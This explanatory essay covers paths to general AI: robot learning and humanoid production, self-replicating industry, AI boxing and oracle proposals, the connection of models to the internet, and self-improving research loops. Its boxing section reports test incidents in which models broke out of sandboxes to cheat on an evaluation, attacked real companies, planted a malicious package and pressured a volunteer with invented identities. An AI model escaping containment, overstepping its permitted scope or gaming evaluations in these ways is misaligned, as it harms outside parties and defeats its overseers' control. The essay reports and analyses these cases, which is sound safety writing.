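| Pick an object up from the floor | Whole humanoid | 46% |
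| General picking and placing | Two arms with grippers | 74% |
| Precise insertion | Two arms with grippers | 90% |

Google followed this with Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box, and found success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the task. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them in order for assembly. One model followed the workflow and another moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

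Google did not disclose how many attempts the humanoid made or how fast it worked. If the 96% applies to each bracket and the robot handles one a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, so a person would have to stay nearby.

Homes are less predictable than factories. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoid robots from the Californian company Figure completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen. The jobs were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole job.

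Robots still need training for each new use. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers, who upload demonstrations, adapt a model, test it and collect more data where it fails (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The failures are mundane, such as a garment turned inside out, an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop or a part that landed in the wrong position. One early user has a driverless wheel loader filling dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah. Most of the newer users ran the model on Physical Intelligence's servers, and some had trouble with their network connections.

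### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but nobody had a similar store of robot movements. To measure the difference, Ken Goldberg (2025), in *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, converted the words and images behind a large vision-language model into the time a person would need to take them in, and got roughly 100,000 years. The figure can be checked for text alone, since reading ten trillion words at 240 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 80,000 years.

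By comparison, IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in most of a year. That is about 11 years, roughly 1/9,000 of Goldberg's figure. The comparison is rough, because a model may learn very different amounts from an hour of robot experience and an hour of reading, and a VLA keeps much of what its underlying model learned from reading.

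Developers are trying several ways to close the gap. Remote control, or teleoperation, gives the most useful recordings because they contain the exact commands sent to the robot, but each operator can produce only one hour of data per hour of work. Simulation is much faster. Ten thousand simulated robots running at ten times real speed would gain 100,000 years of experience in a year. Simulators handle walking and balance well, but cloth, food and sticky lids are hard to simulate, so skills learned in simulation may fail on a real robot.

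Video of people is plentiful and shows real objects. It contains no motor commands, and human hands differ from robot ones, but it still seems to help a great deal. When Figure trained its model without its dataset of human behaviour, the success rate in unfamiliar homes fell from 56% to 9%. In October the video company Runway presented Praxis-1. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026), the model learned mostly from footage of actions filmed from the outside and relied little on remote-controlled demonstrations.

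Video can also train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. π0.7 uses one to generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds ahead, and the action expert then produces the movements to reach that state. This was critical when the developers asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what its training data had always shown.

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, recommends making robots useful by conventional engineering first, so that customers pay for them and the robots collect data while they work. A large enough fleet would close the gap quickly. The research firm Counterpoint counts about 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. If each recorded eight hours a day, together they would collect 100,000 years of data in about eight years. Half a million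 robots would need about seven months.

But those hours would have to be varied. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse than the second on new tasks. A thousand robots that sort the same brackets all year would add many hours but little variety. Poor recordings are less of a problem than they used to be. π0.7's training data includes failures, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes, so the operator can ask for fast, high-quality work when the robot is running.

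### Brooks's objection about touch

Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 for building robots up from simple behaviours, thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that skilled hands depend on touch, and that video of people working does not record it. More data did improve speech and image recognition, but only after engineers had spent decades learning to capture sound and pictures in a useful form, and nobody has done that for touch. Fortune (2025) reports that the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, and that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

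People who expect scaling to work can point to what robots already do without a sense of touch. π0.7 takes camera images and joint positions as input, yet robots running it make espresso and peel vegetables with simple two-fingered grippers. Joint positions also carry some information about force, because an arm that stops short of its target is probably pushing against something. Scientific American reports that in March 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such robots use, called the remaining gap "a few-years-away problem".

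The Gemini Robotics 2 results give Brooks some support. The robot unscrews a bulb 92% of the time but screws one in only 36% of the time. In the second task, the fingers hide the thread, and a person would feel a bad start before seeing it. Better training could still fix the problem without touch sensors, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved on many tasks within four months.

Brooks also predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. The Mercedes trial is a proof of concept, and outsiders can't tell whether it comes close to refuting him without knowing its costs. If he is right, Moravec's observation still holds, and transformative AI is more likely to come first from software.

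### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, thinks language models are the wrong way to reach human-level intelligence. A large language model is trained on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 2 million bytes a second, so the child has received about as much data through sight. From this data the child learns how objects move, fall and break. LeCun concludes that a system needs to learn from the physical world in a similar way, and that text contains too little information to be a substitute.

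LeCun proposes a world model that predicts an abstract summary of the next moment, because exact pixels include details nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. To act, the system predicts the results of many possible series of actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which he helped to develop in 2025, works like this. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

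The mathematical proofs of late 2026 are evidence against the view that language models can't reason or plan well. LeCun could still be right about physical common sense, but even then, robots would not necessarily come first. V-JEPA 2 learned almost everything from video that other people had filmed, so a company with a huge video library and no robots could build the same kind of system. Google owns YouTube and also has a leading language model and partners that make robots.

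### China's bet on embodied AI

In China, the idea that general AI might come through robots has official support. According to *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the United States and Europe focus on language models, while China takes a broader view and sees robots, drones and vehicles as a critical path to general AI. The Chinese government included embodied AI in its annual work report in 2025, and the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan list it among the industries of the future.

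China is probably backing robots more for economic growth and military power than for general AI. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, ranks general AI behind those two aims, as only a possible benefit. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe similar hopes that robots will help with a sluggish economy and an ageing population. These aims give officials good reason to buy robots that do one job cheaply, much as the Pentagon's interest in cheap drones favours narrow autonomy.

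The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has more direct ambitions. In 2024 it presented Tong Tong, a virtual child that explores a simulated home and sets itself small tasks, such as wiping up spilled milk. The institute compared Tong Tong's abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old. Tong Tong's body is simulated, so even this project, which takes embodiment more seriously than most, doesn't depend on owning robots.

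### Who makes the robots and their parts

China leads in the production of humanoid robots. Stanciuc (2026), in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*, reports that Chinese companies make about 97% of the humanoids shipped, and credits cheap hardware, a deep network of suppliers and state backing. Counterpoint puts shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 16,000 humanoids, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech made about three-quarters of them.

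Total shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of the year are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that one research firm counted 19,100, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, and an industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites an official's figure of more than 40,000. The highest count is over twice the lowest, but the industry is growing very fast by any of them. Many of these robots are research machines, and a laboratory that buys one still has to supply most of its skills.

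The hardest part to get is the precision reducer, a compact set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Harmonic Drive Systems in Japan and Leaderdrive in China are leading makers. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the supply of reducers limits world production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, about eight times the third-quarter pace. Counterpoint found that shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year. If that growth continued, production would reach the limit in about 18 months, but Epoch AI expects suppliers to expand before then.

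### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all the work of building more robots, and the factories, mines and power plants needed to make them, production would speed up as the number of robots grew. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research group, called this an "industrial explosion" in a 2025 essay. They expect three stages. At first, AI tells human workers what to do at each step, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the stock of machines doubles about once a year. Eventually, machines that build with individual molecules could copy themselves in days or weeks.

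Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. To see how, suppose each dollar's worth of machines and factories produces *r* dollars of goods a year, the owners put a share *s* of that into new machines and factories, and a fraction *d* of the stock wears out each year. The stock and its output then grow at the rate *sr* − *d*, and double in ln 2 / (*sr* − *d*) years. With *r* = 1, *s* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, the doubling time is almost exactly one year. Today's economy can't grow this way because each new machine needs a worker, and the number of workers barely changes.

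A second identical factory makes as much as the first, but twice as many researchers seldom produce twice as many good ideas. This is one reason to take the physical loop seriously. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill even argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in industry than in software.

The estimates assume that robots can do everything, but the loop can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. Chip factories and mines take years to build. Epoch AI finds that robot output now doubles about every three years on average across all types, and that it can't grow much faster until new factories open. The company Almond already has a very small example of the loop, in which its two-armed robot smooths the edges of spacers that go into the same model of robot. People and ordinary machines still do nearly everything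 else.

Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to general AI and still win the industrial one. China has about 28% of the world's manufacturing and the United States about 17%. If both economies doubled every year once they had the necessary AI, the United States would need a head start of nearly nine months to catch up with China's industry. With a shorter lead, China's industry would remain larger.

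### Whether transformative effects have to wait for robots

Doubling the economy every year is far more than AI would have to do to count as transformative. The industrial revolution cut the time world output took to double from centuries to a few decades. World output now grows by about 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. If AI raised growth to 10%, output would double in about seven years. That would arguably be a comparable change, and it might not require robots to replace people.

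AI could also meet Karnofsky's checklist without robot workers. For the science item, technicians or automated equipment could carry out the experiments. For the labour item, AI could qualify by share of wages without doing most physical jobs, because office work pays more on average than farming.

Physical work would still limit how much AI could speed up a project. If physical work takes 40% of the time needed to design, test and build a new power plant, instant and perfect thinking would make the project only two and a half times as fast. AI could improve on that somewhat by choosing designs that are easier to build and by directing workers well. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a tenfold gain from this seems optimistic. The average American worker produces only about three or four times as much as the average worker worldwide, and much of that difference comes from better machines.

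Large effects could therefore begin with software and human workers doing the physical tasks, which would favour whoever had the best models. But the supply of workers is limited, so a country would need an enormous number of robots to keep growing at anything like the pace in Binder's estimate.

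## AI kept in a box, and how models came to be connected to the internet

A program without a body can still do a great deal if it has a network connection, so for years a common proposal for making advanced AI safe was to withhold one. Companies instead gradually connected their models to the internet from 2021 on. By the time people were arguing about whether general AI had arrived, the systems in dispute could already browse the web and run code.

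### Three meanings of "boxed"

People call an AI "boxed" when it has no body, has no connection to outside networks, or runs inside a restricted test environment. An AI can meet any one of these conditions without the others.

Lacking a body is the weakest restriction, because a program with internet access and some money can pay people to do physical work or send a design to a factory. Lacking an internet connection is much stricter, because the model can then affect the outside world only through the people who use it. Its effects can still be widespread if it has many users. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the model could not open a web page, but a million people signed up within five days, and some copied code it had written straight onto their own computers.

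A sandbox is a restricted test environment that software isolates from the rest of a computer system. A program inside it can use only the files and tools that the testers provide, but these may include an internet connection. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran agents in sandboxes that separated them from its own systems but let them reach the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, but some used the internet connection to target real people and organisations.

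### An AI that only answers questions

The original proposal was to isolate the AI and also limit what it was used for. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an "Oracle AI" as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Someone could ask an oracle how to cure a disease, but people would decide whether to follow its advice and would carry it out themselves.

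The case for building such a system has five premises:

1. Nobody can be sure in advance that a very capable AI has safe goals.
2. An AI can do harm only through its connections to the world.
3. Its operators can close all of these except a narrow channel for questions and answers.
4. The answers are useful, and people can judge them without being manipulated.
5. Developers will choose to keep the AI isolated, even if connecting it would earn more money or rivals have connected theirs.

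Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* lists the problems they worked through, including physical security, the oracle's possible use of social engineering, and which questions are safe to ask. They also considered "utility indifference", designing an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a particular event, such as its own shutdown.

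Some critics doubt that an oracle would be passive. Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* describes their objection that answering correctly already involves optimising for a goal, because the system has to select a few correct beliefs from a vast number of wrong ones. This alone is no reason to expect an escape attempt, since a pocket calculator also selects correct answers. The objection is more serious for a system that can plan, because it would have a reason to seek more data and computing power to improve its answers.

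Manipulation is hard to study before a superhuman manipulator exists. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, played a boxed AI in text conversations with two volunteers. Both had been sure that nothing could persuade them to let the AI out, but both did. The evidence is thin, because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and lost two of three later games, but it suggests that even a human can sometimes persuade someone to release a boxed AI within a couple of hours.

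### Chalmers's argument against a perfect seal

Chalmers considered a stricter box. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that October, lists his conditions. Developers would create the AI inside a simulated world, let in no outside information, leave no "red pills" (things that would reveal the simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*) and go slowly. People could watch the simulation, but the AI must never learn how they reacted, because that could help it talk its way out.

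A year later, Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* that a perfectly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful only if it affects people, and for that they must at least observe it. Once they observe it, information passes from the simulated world into the real one and can change how they act.

An operator can make a boxed AI safer by limiting how many bits it can output, but the AI then becomes less useful. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so *n* answers can pick out one of 2ⁿ possibilities. Twenty answers are therefore enough to identify the best of a million candidate drugs. The full design of a new machine takes many thousands of bits, which is enough to include a harmful feature that its readers would miss. Even a single yes-or-no answer is dangerous if it is wrong about whether a reactor is safe and the operator trusts it.

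Chalmers's argument rules out a perfect box, but an imperfect one could still be useful, especially where people can check the AI's answers mechanically. For example, a program can check a mathematical proof written in Lean without anyone having to trust the AI or read the proof. A cautious operator could run the check, delete the proof and keep only the one-bit result that the theorem is true. But few valuable questions can be checked this way, and no program can confirm that a business plan or a peace proposal is sound.

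Pretraining language models on internet text broke Chalmers's rule against outside information before the models could browse the web. That text includes many descriptions of people, computer networks and even AI safety tests. Isolating a model after pretraining doesn't remove this information, though it can still stop the model from acting directly on the outside world.

### How companies connected their models

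Developers connected large language models to the internet within a few years of building the first ones, while the models were still too weak to worry most people. This contradicted the assumption that developers would choose to keep AI isolated.

In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-only browser. It searched Bing, followed links and collected quotations to support its answers. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser. WebGPT was still a question-answering system, much like an oracle, but it could read the live web. Its developers noted that even following a link can have side effects. They judged that the model was nowhere near capable enough to exploit them, but warned that the risk would grow as models became more capable.

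ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, let a model use outside services as well as read text. A company described its service in a form the model could use, and the model called on that service when a user's request needed it. Early partners included the grocery service Instacart, the travel company Expedia and Zapier, which connects thousands of other applications. A conversation could now lead to a grocery delivery. OpenAI was still fairly careful, limiting its own browsing plugin to retrieving pages and putting a firewall around a tool that ran the model's code.

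Plugins worked only with services that had agreed to take part. In October 2024 Anthropic removed this limit by releasing a version of Claude that operated a computer as a person does. Software sent the model screenshots, and the model replied with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. It could in principle use any program or website that a person could, but it was clumsy and completed about 15% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use on which people score above 70%. For safety, Anthropic had kept the model off the internet while training this skill, but customers could give the finished model internet access.

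In 2025 companies turned these abilities into products that worked for long stretches with little help. OpenAI's Operator, released in January, filled in forms and placed orders in its own browser. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February, edited files and ran commands on a programmer's machine. When OpenAI launched a new coding agent called Codex in May, it cut off the agent's internet access during each task. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI let users turn access on. Access was useful to programmers because most software depends on packages that other people have published online.

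By 2026 developers had also begun to replace human approval with automatic checks. According to Anthropic (2026), a separate program in Claude Code's "auto mode" examines proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. Claude Code asks the user for approval only after three blocks in a row. Anthropic has also opened a preview of a shared standard for agents that operate physical devices in laboratories and factories, so some models that began as chatbots may soon control physical equipment as well as use the internet.

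### Why agents outcompete tools

Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that developers could avoid much of the danger by building "tool AI". His example was a map program, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would make this arrangement unstable.

One reason is that an agent gets more done. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and a model needs five seconds for each. Working alone, it finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving every step, the job takes nearly two hours, and the person can do little else. Doubling the model's speed would then save only about eight minutes. As models become faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the total time and cost, so a company gains more by no longer requiring approval.

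Gwern's other, less obvious reason is that an agent should also be better at thinking. A system that learns to choose actions can learn which data to study, how long to work on a problem, and when to consult other software or the internet. A tool that relies on someone else to make those choices will usually give worse answers. WebGPT is an early example. OpenAI wanted it only to answer questions, and connected it to the internet because looking things up improved the answers.

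The record since 2016 mostly supports Gwern's argument. Every major developer now sells agents, and each step towards connection gave customers something they wanted, such as current prices, access to their own files, or work finished overnight. But the argument explains the general direction better than it predicts particular products. Where a mistake would do more harm than a delay, as with large payments, customers may prefer to keep a person in charge. A law that applied to every developer could also preserve a restriction that no company would keep alone. Without such a law, a developer that isolates its own model doesn't stop rivals from connecting theirs.

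### Where isolation survives

AI models are still kept off the internet where secrecy matters more than convenience. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network with no internet connection. The model could read files but not learn from them, to keep secrets out of its weights. Companies and hospitals can do something similar on a smaller scale by downloading an open model and running it on their own machines.

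These arrangements protect an organisation's information from outsiders but, unlike the oracle proposal, are not designed to protect outsiders from the AI. An intelligence agency that trusts its closed network may connect a model to many important systems inside it, where a mistake could do more damage than on the public web. If a secret state project built the first general AI, it would probably be offline in this limited sense.

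Safety testing is the other main setting where models are still kept isolated. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure everything it can do, so they have good reason to keep the model away from real targets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), most of the company's cybersecurity tests are meant to run without an internet connection.

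### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and AISI disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems.

| Tester or developer | Disclosed | How the models got online | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Broke out of a closed test environment | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data |
| Anthropic | 30 July and 9 September | Misconfigured test environments | Several organisations' systems, in four incidents |
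| AISI | 4 August | Testers deliberately allowed it | A public software project and other real targets |
| Meta | 5 August | Misconfigured test environment | Another company's service |
| Google | 18 September | The same fault as at other companies | Three companies' systems |

The clearest failure to keep AI in a box happened at OpenAI. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that two models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Earlier writers had worried that a boxed AI would persuade its keepers to release it, but these models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

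OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its test runs, where it found three incidents. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious except a fourth, from January, that staff had identified in August. Irregular, an outside company that builds cybersecurity tests, had made all the environments involved. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. The machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither had noticed.

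The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.
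- An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It stopped when it later recognised a real target, though in most reruns from earlier points it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the January incident, broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The research model had reached the internet before any customer used it, so an unreleased model is not necessarily safely contained. This is especially relevant to which AI comes first, because companies' strongest models are often unreleased.

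In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operations. It said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, which was arguably reasonable given the instructions. By September the company had changed its view and called the behaviour misaligned. It identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would require it to stop, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

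Experiments on Mythos 5 gave the company reason to revise its view. Researchers restarted the model at various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test is a poor guide to how they would behave on the real internet.

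Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between copies of Claude and no goal beyond the assigned task. This suggests that a model can do damage outside its box while trying to finish an exercise, without wanting to be free. These are the company's own judgements, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

Chalmers wanted to stop an AI in a simulated world from discovering the real one, but in these incidents models with access to the real world treated it as a simulation. Anthropic suggests this may be because many training environments are simulations, so a model may favour that conclusion whenever it is unsure. If so, telling a model that it is boxed is risky unless the box works, because the model may treat real harm as simulated.

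Meta and Google also used Irregular's tests. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had accidentally given its model internet access, according to a statement quoted in CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google's case dates from May. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports Google's explanation that Gemini treated the three websites it entered as within the scope of its test, and stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Irregular said it had since fixed all the known problems. Three of the leading developers had relied on one supplier for isolation, so a similar fault could affect all of them.

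AISI's case was different because its agents' internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this from the accidental access in Anthropic's own tests. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

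AISI's testers had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, the same reason programmers wanted Codex online. The institute says the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. WebGPT's developers had warned in 2021 that this risk would grow. AISI now requires a specific justification before connecting an agent under test to the internet.

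## Software agents that speed up AI research

By late 2026 the most capable AI systems were software that companies had built. One reason to expect general AI to come from the same source is that software can learn from text that people have already written. Developers can also copy a finished program at once and sell it long before it matches people at everything, and the revenue helps pay for the next model. AI research is mostly done on computers, so a good enough program can help build its successor.

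A rich rival could make up for a disadvantage in data, copying or revenue by spending more. Self-improvement would be harder to match because each gain would help produce the next, so a developer that started early might keep extending its lead.

### Data, copies and revenue

Internet text gave software its lead over robots, but the supply is limited. A common rule of thumb is that developers get the best results when they enlarge the network and its training text in the same proportion. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so each should grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year. After four years developers would want 25 times as much text, but the supply of human writing doesn't grow that fast.

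Developers can use reinforcement learning to get more data from a model's attempts at tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this has worked well for code and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Software still has an advantage over robots, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and breaks nothing.

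The computers that train a model can run many copies of it afterwards. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, a third of what training takes. A data centre that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore produce up to 30 trillion tokens in the next 100. If a human worker's output equals ten tokens a second for eight hours a day, that is the output of about a million people. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient when they generate text one token at a time, and a model may need many more tokens than a person to solve the same problem. All the copies would also have the same blind spots.

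The combined revenue of frontier AI companies has grown faster each year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, when he wrote, at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026, excluding Google's Gemini. Total growth can accelerate even if no single company's growth does. Todd finds that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it each year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold each year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Still, no robot maker or secret military programme has a comparable source of income.

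Of these advantages, only revenue depends much on the internet, because most customers reach models online. A government laboratory could train on stored text and copy its model across a closed network. Research agents need access to their developer's computers more than to the open web. The argument therefore favours software over robots and companies over states, but it does not show that the first general AI will be online when it appears.

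### The feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the self-improvement argument in a 2025 summary published by Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They consider AI systems that could handle the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. They argue that AI could improve a great deal on existing chips, through better network designs, training methods and data, in reply to sceptics who often object that progress would soon have to wait for better chips. This feedback loop would need no new factories, unlike one in which robots build robots.

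As software improves, the same computers can run more AI systems that do research, or better ones. But the easy improvements are found first, so later ones take more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much a developer can get out of a given amount of compute. If doubling all the research ever done made software four times as efficient, which is two doublings, *r* would be 2.

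The effect on speed follows in three steps:

1. Doubling efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before.
2. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before, which is the same as 2^((1−*r*)/*r*).

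Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes three months. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 years |

Taken literally, the formula gives infinite efficiency in under two and a half years when *r* is 1.2. That can't happen, so *r* would have to fall as researchers ran out of improvements. The practical question is how much software could improve before *r* falls.

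Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast cumulative research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubled every eight months and cumulative research effort every ten, *r* would be 10/8, or 1.25. Forethought reports that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put *r* above 1. If so, the first systems that can fully automate AI research could produce much better ones within months, even with no new chips.

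The data behind such estimates are poor. Experts disagree widely about whether the loop would accelerate, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes the disagreement to flawed data and models. For example, Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers, although those researchers also had more and more compute to work with.

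### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas on the same scarce chips that everything else uses. A simple model treats research effort as the square root of the product of labour and the compute available for experiments, so the two matter equally. If that compute is fixed, doubling the workforce raises effort by only √2, or about 41%. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would then take 1.26 times as long as the one before, and a thousandfold gain would take nearly nine years instead of 19 months. The loop would accelerate only if *r* were above 2.

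The estimate of *r* also depends on whether compute is counted as a research input, and this choice can reverse the forecast. As a hypothetical example, suppose the number of researchers grew by 25% a year, while compute for experiments and software efficiency both tripled each year. Counting only the researchers gives an *r* of ln 3 / ln 1.25, or 4.9, which predicts an explosion. If compute is counted too, effort grew by √(1.25 × 3), or 94% a year, and *r* is about 1.7. This is below the new threshold of 2, so the loop would slow down.

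Eth and Davidson think AI could work around the shortage, because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute halved each time software efficiency doubled, the same chips could run twice as many experiments, and the threshold for *r* would return to 1. But some ideas can only be shown to work at full scale, which takes a training run about as large as the frontier model's.

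Forethought also considers that each new generation of models could take months to train. More efficient training would shorten the runs, and developers can make some improvements, such as better software around a model, without retraining it. Companies could also deliberately restrain the loop, as some proposed in November 2026.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, the independent evaluator, tracks how close AI agents are to doing this research by measuring their time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model usually succeeds more often on tasks that take people a few minutes than on those that take days. METR fits a curve to the model's results, and the time horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%.

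Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In their November update, they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. The outlet also reports that in METR's earlier results, time horizons (the length of tasks AI models can complete) doubled about every four months, which would make them eight times as long in a year.

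A horizon of eight hours, for example, would mean that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person eight hours. When the model succeeds, it usually finishes much sooner than a person would. An employer who needed 99% reliability could trust it only with far shorter tasks.

The measure is least certain for long tasks, because paying skilled people to spend days on each one is expensive. By January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. Estimates of the pace also differ. In its original results of March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, rather than every four.

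Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that needs judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job, so the failure on that task is direct evidence that agents could not yet carry out the whole research process.

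### METR's assessment of Anthropic

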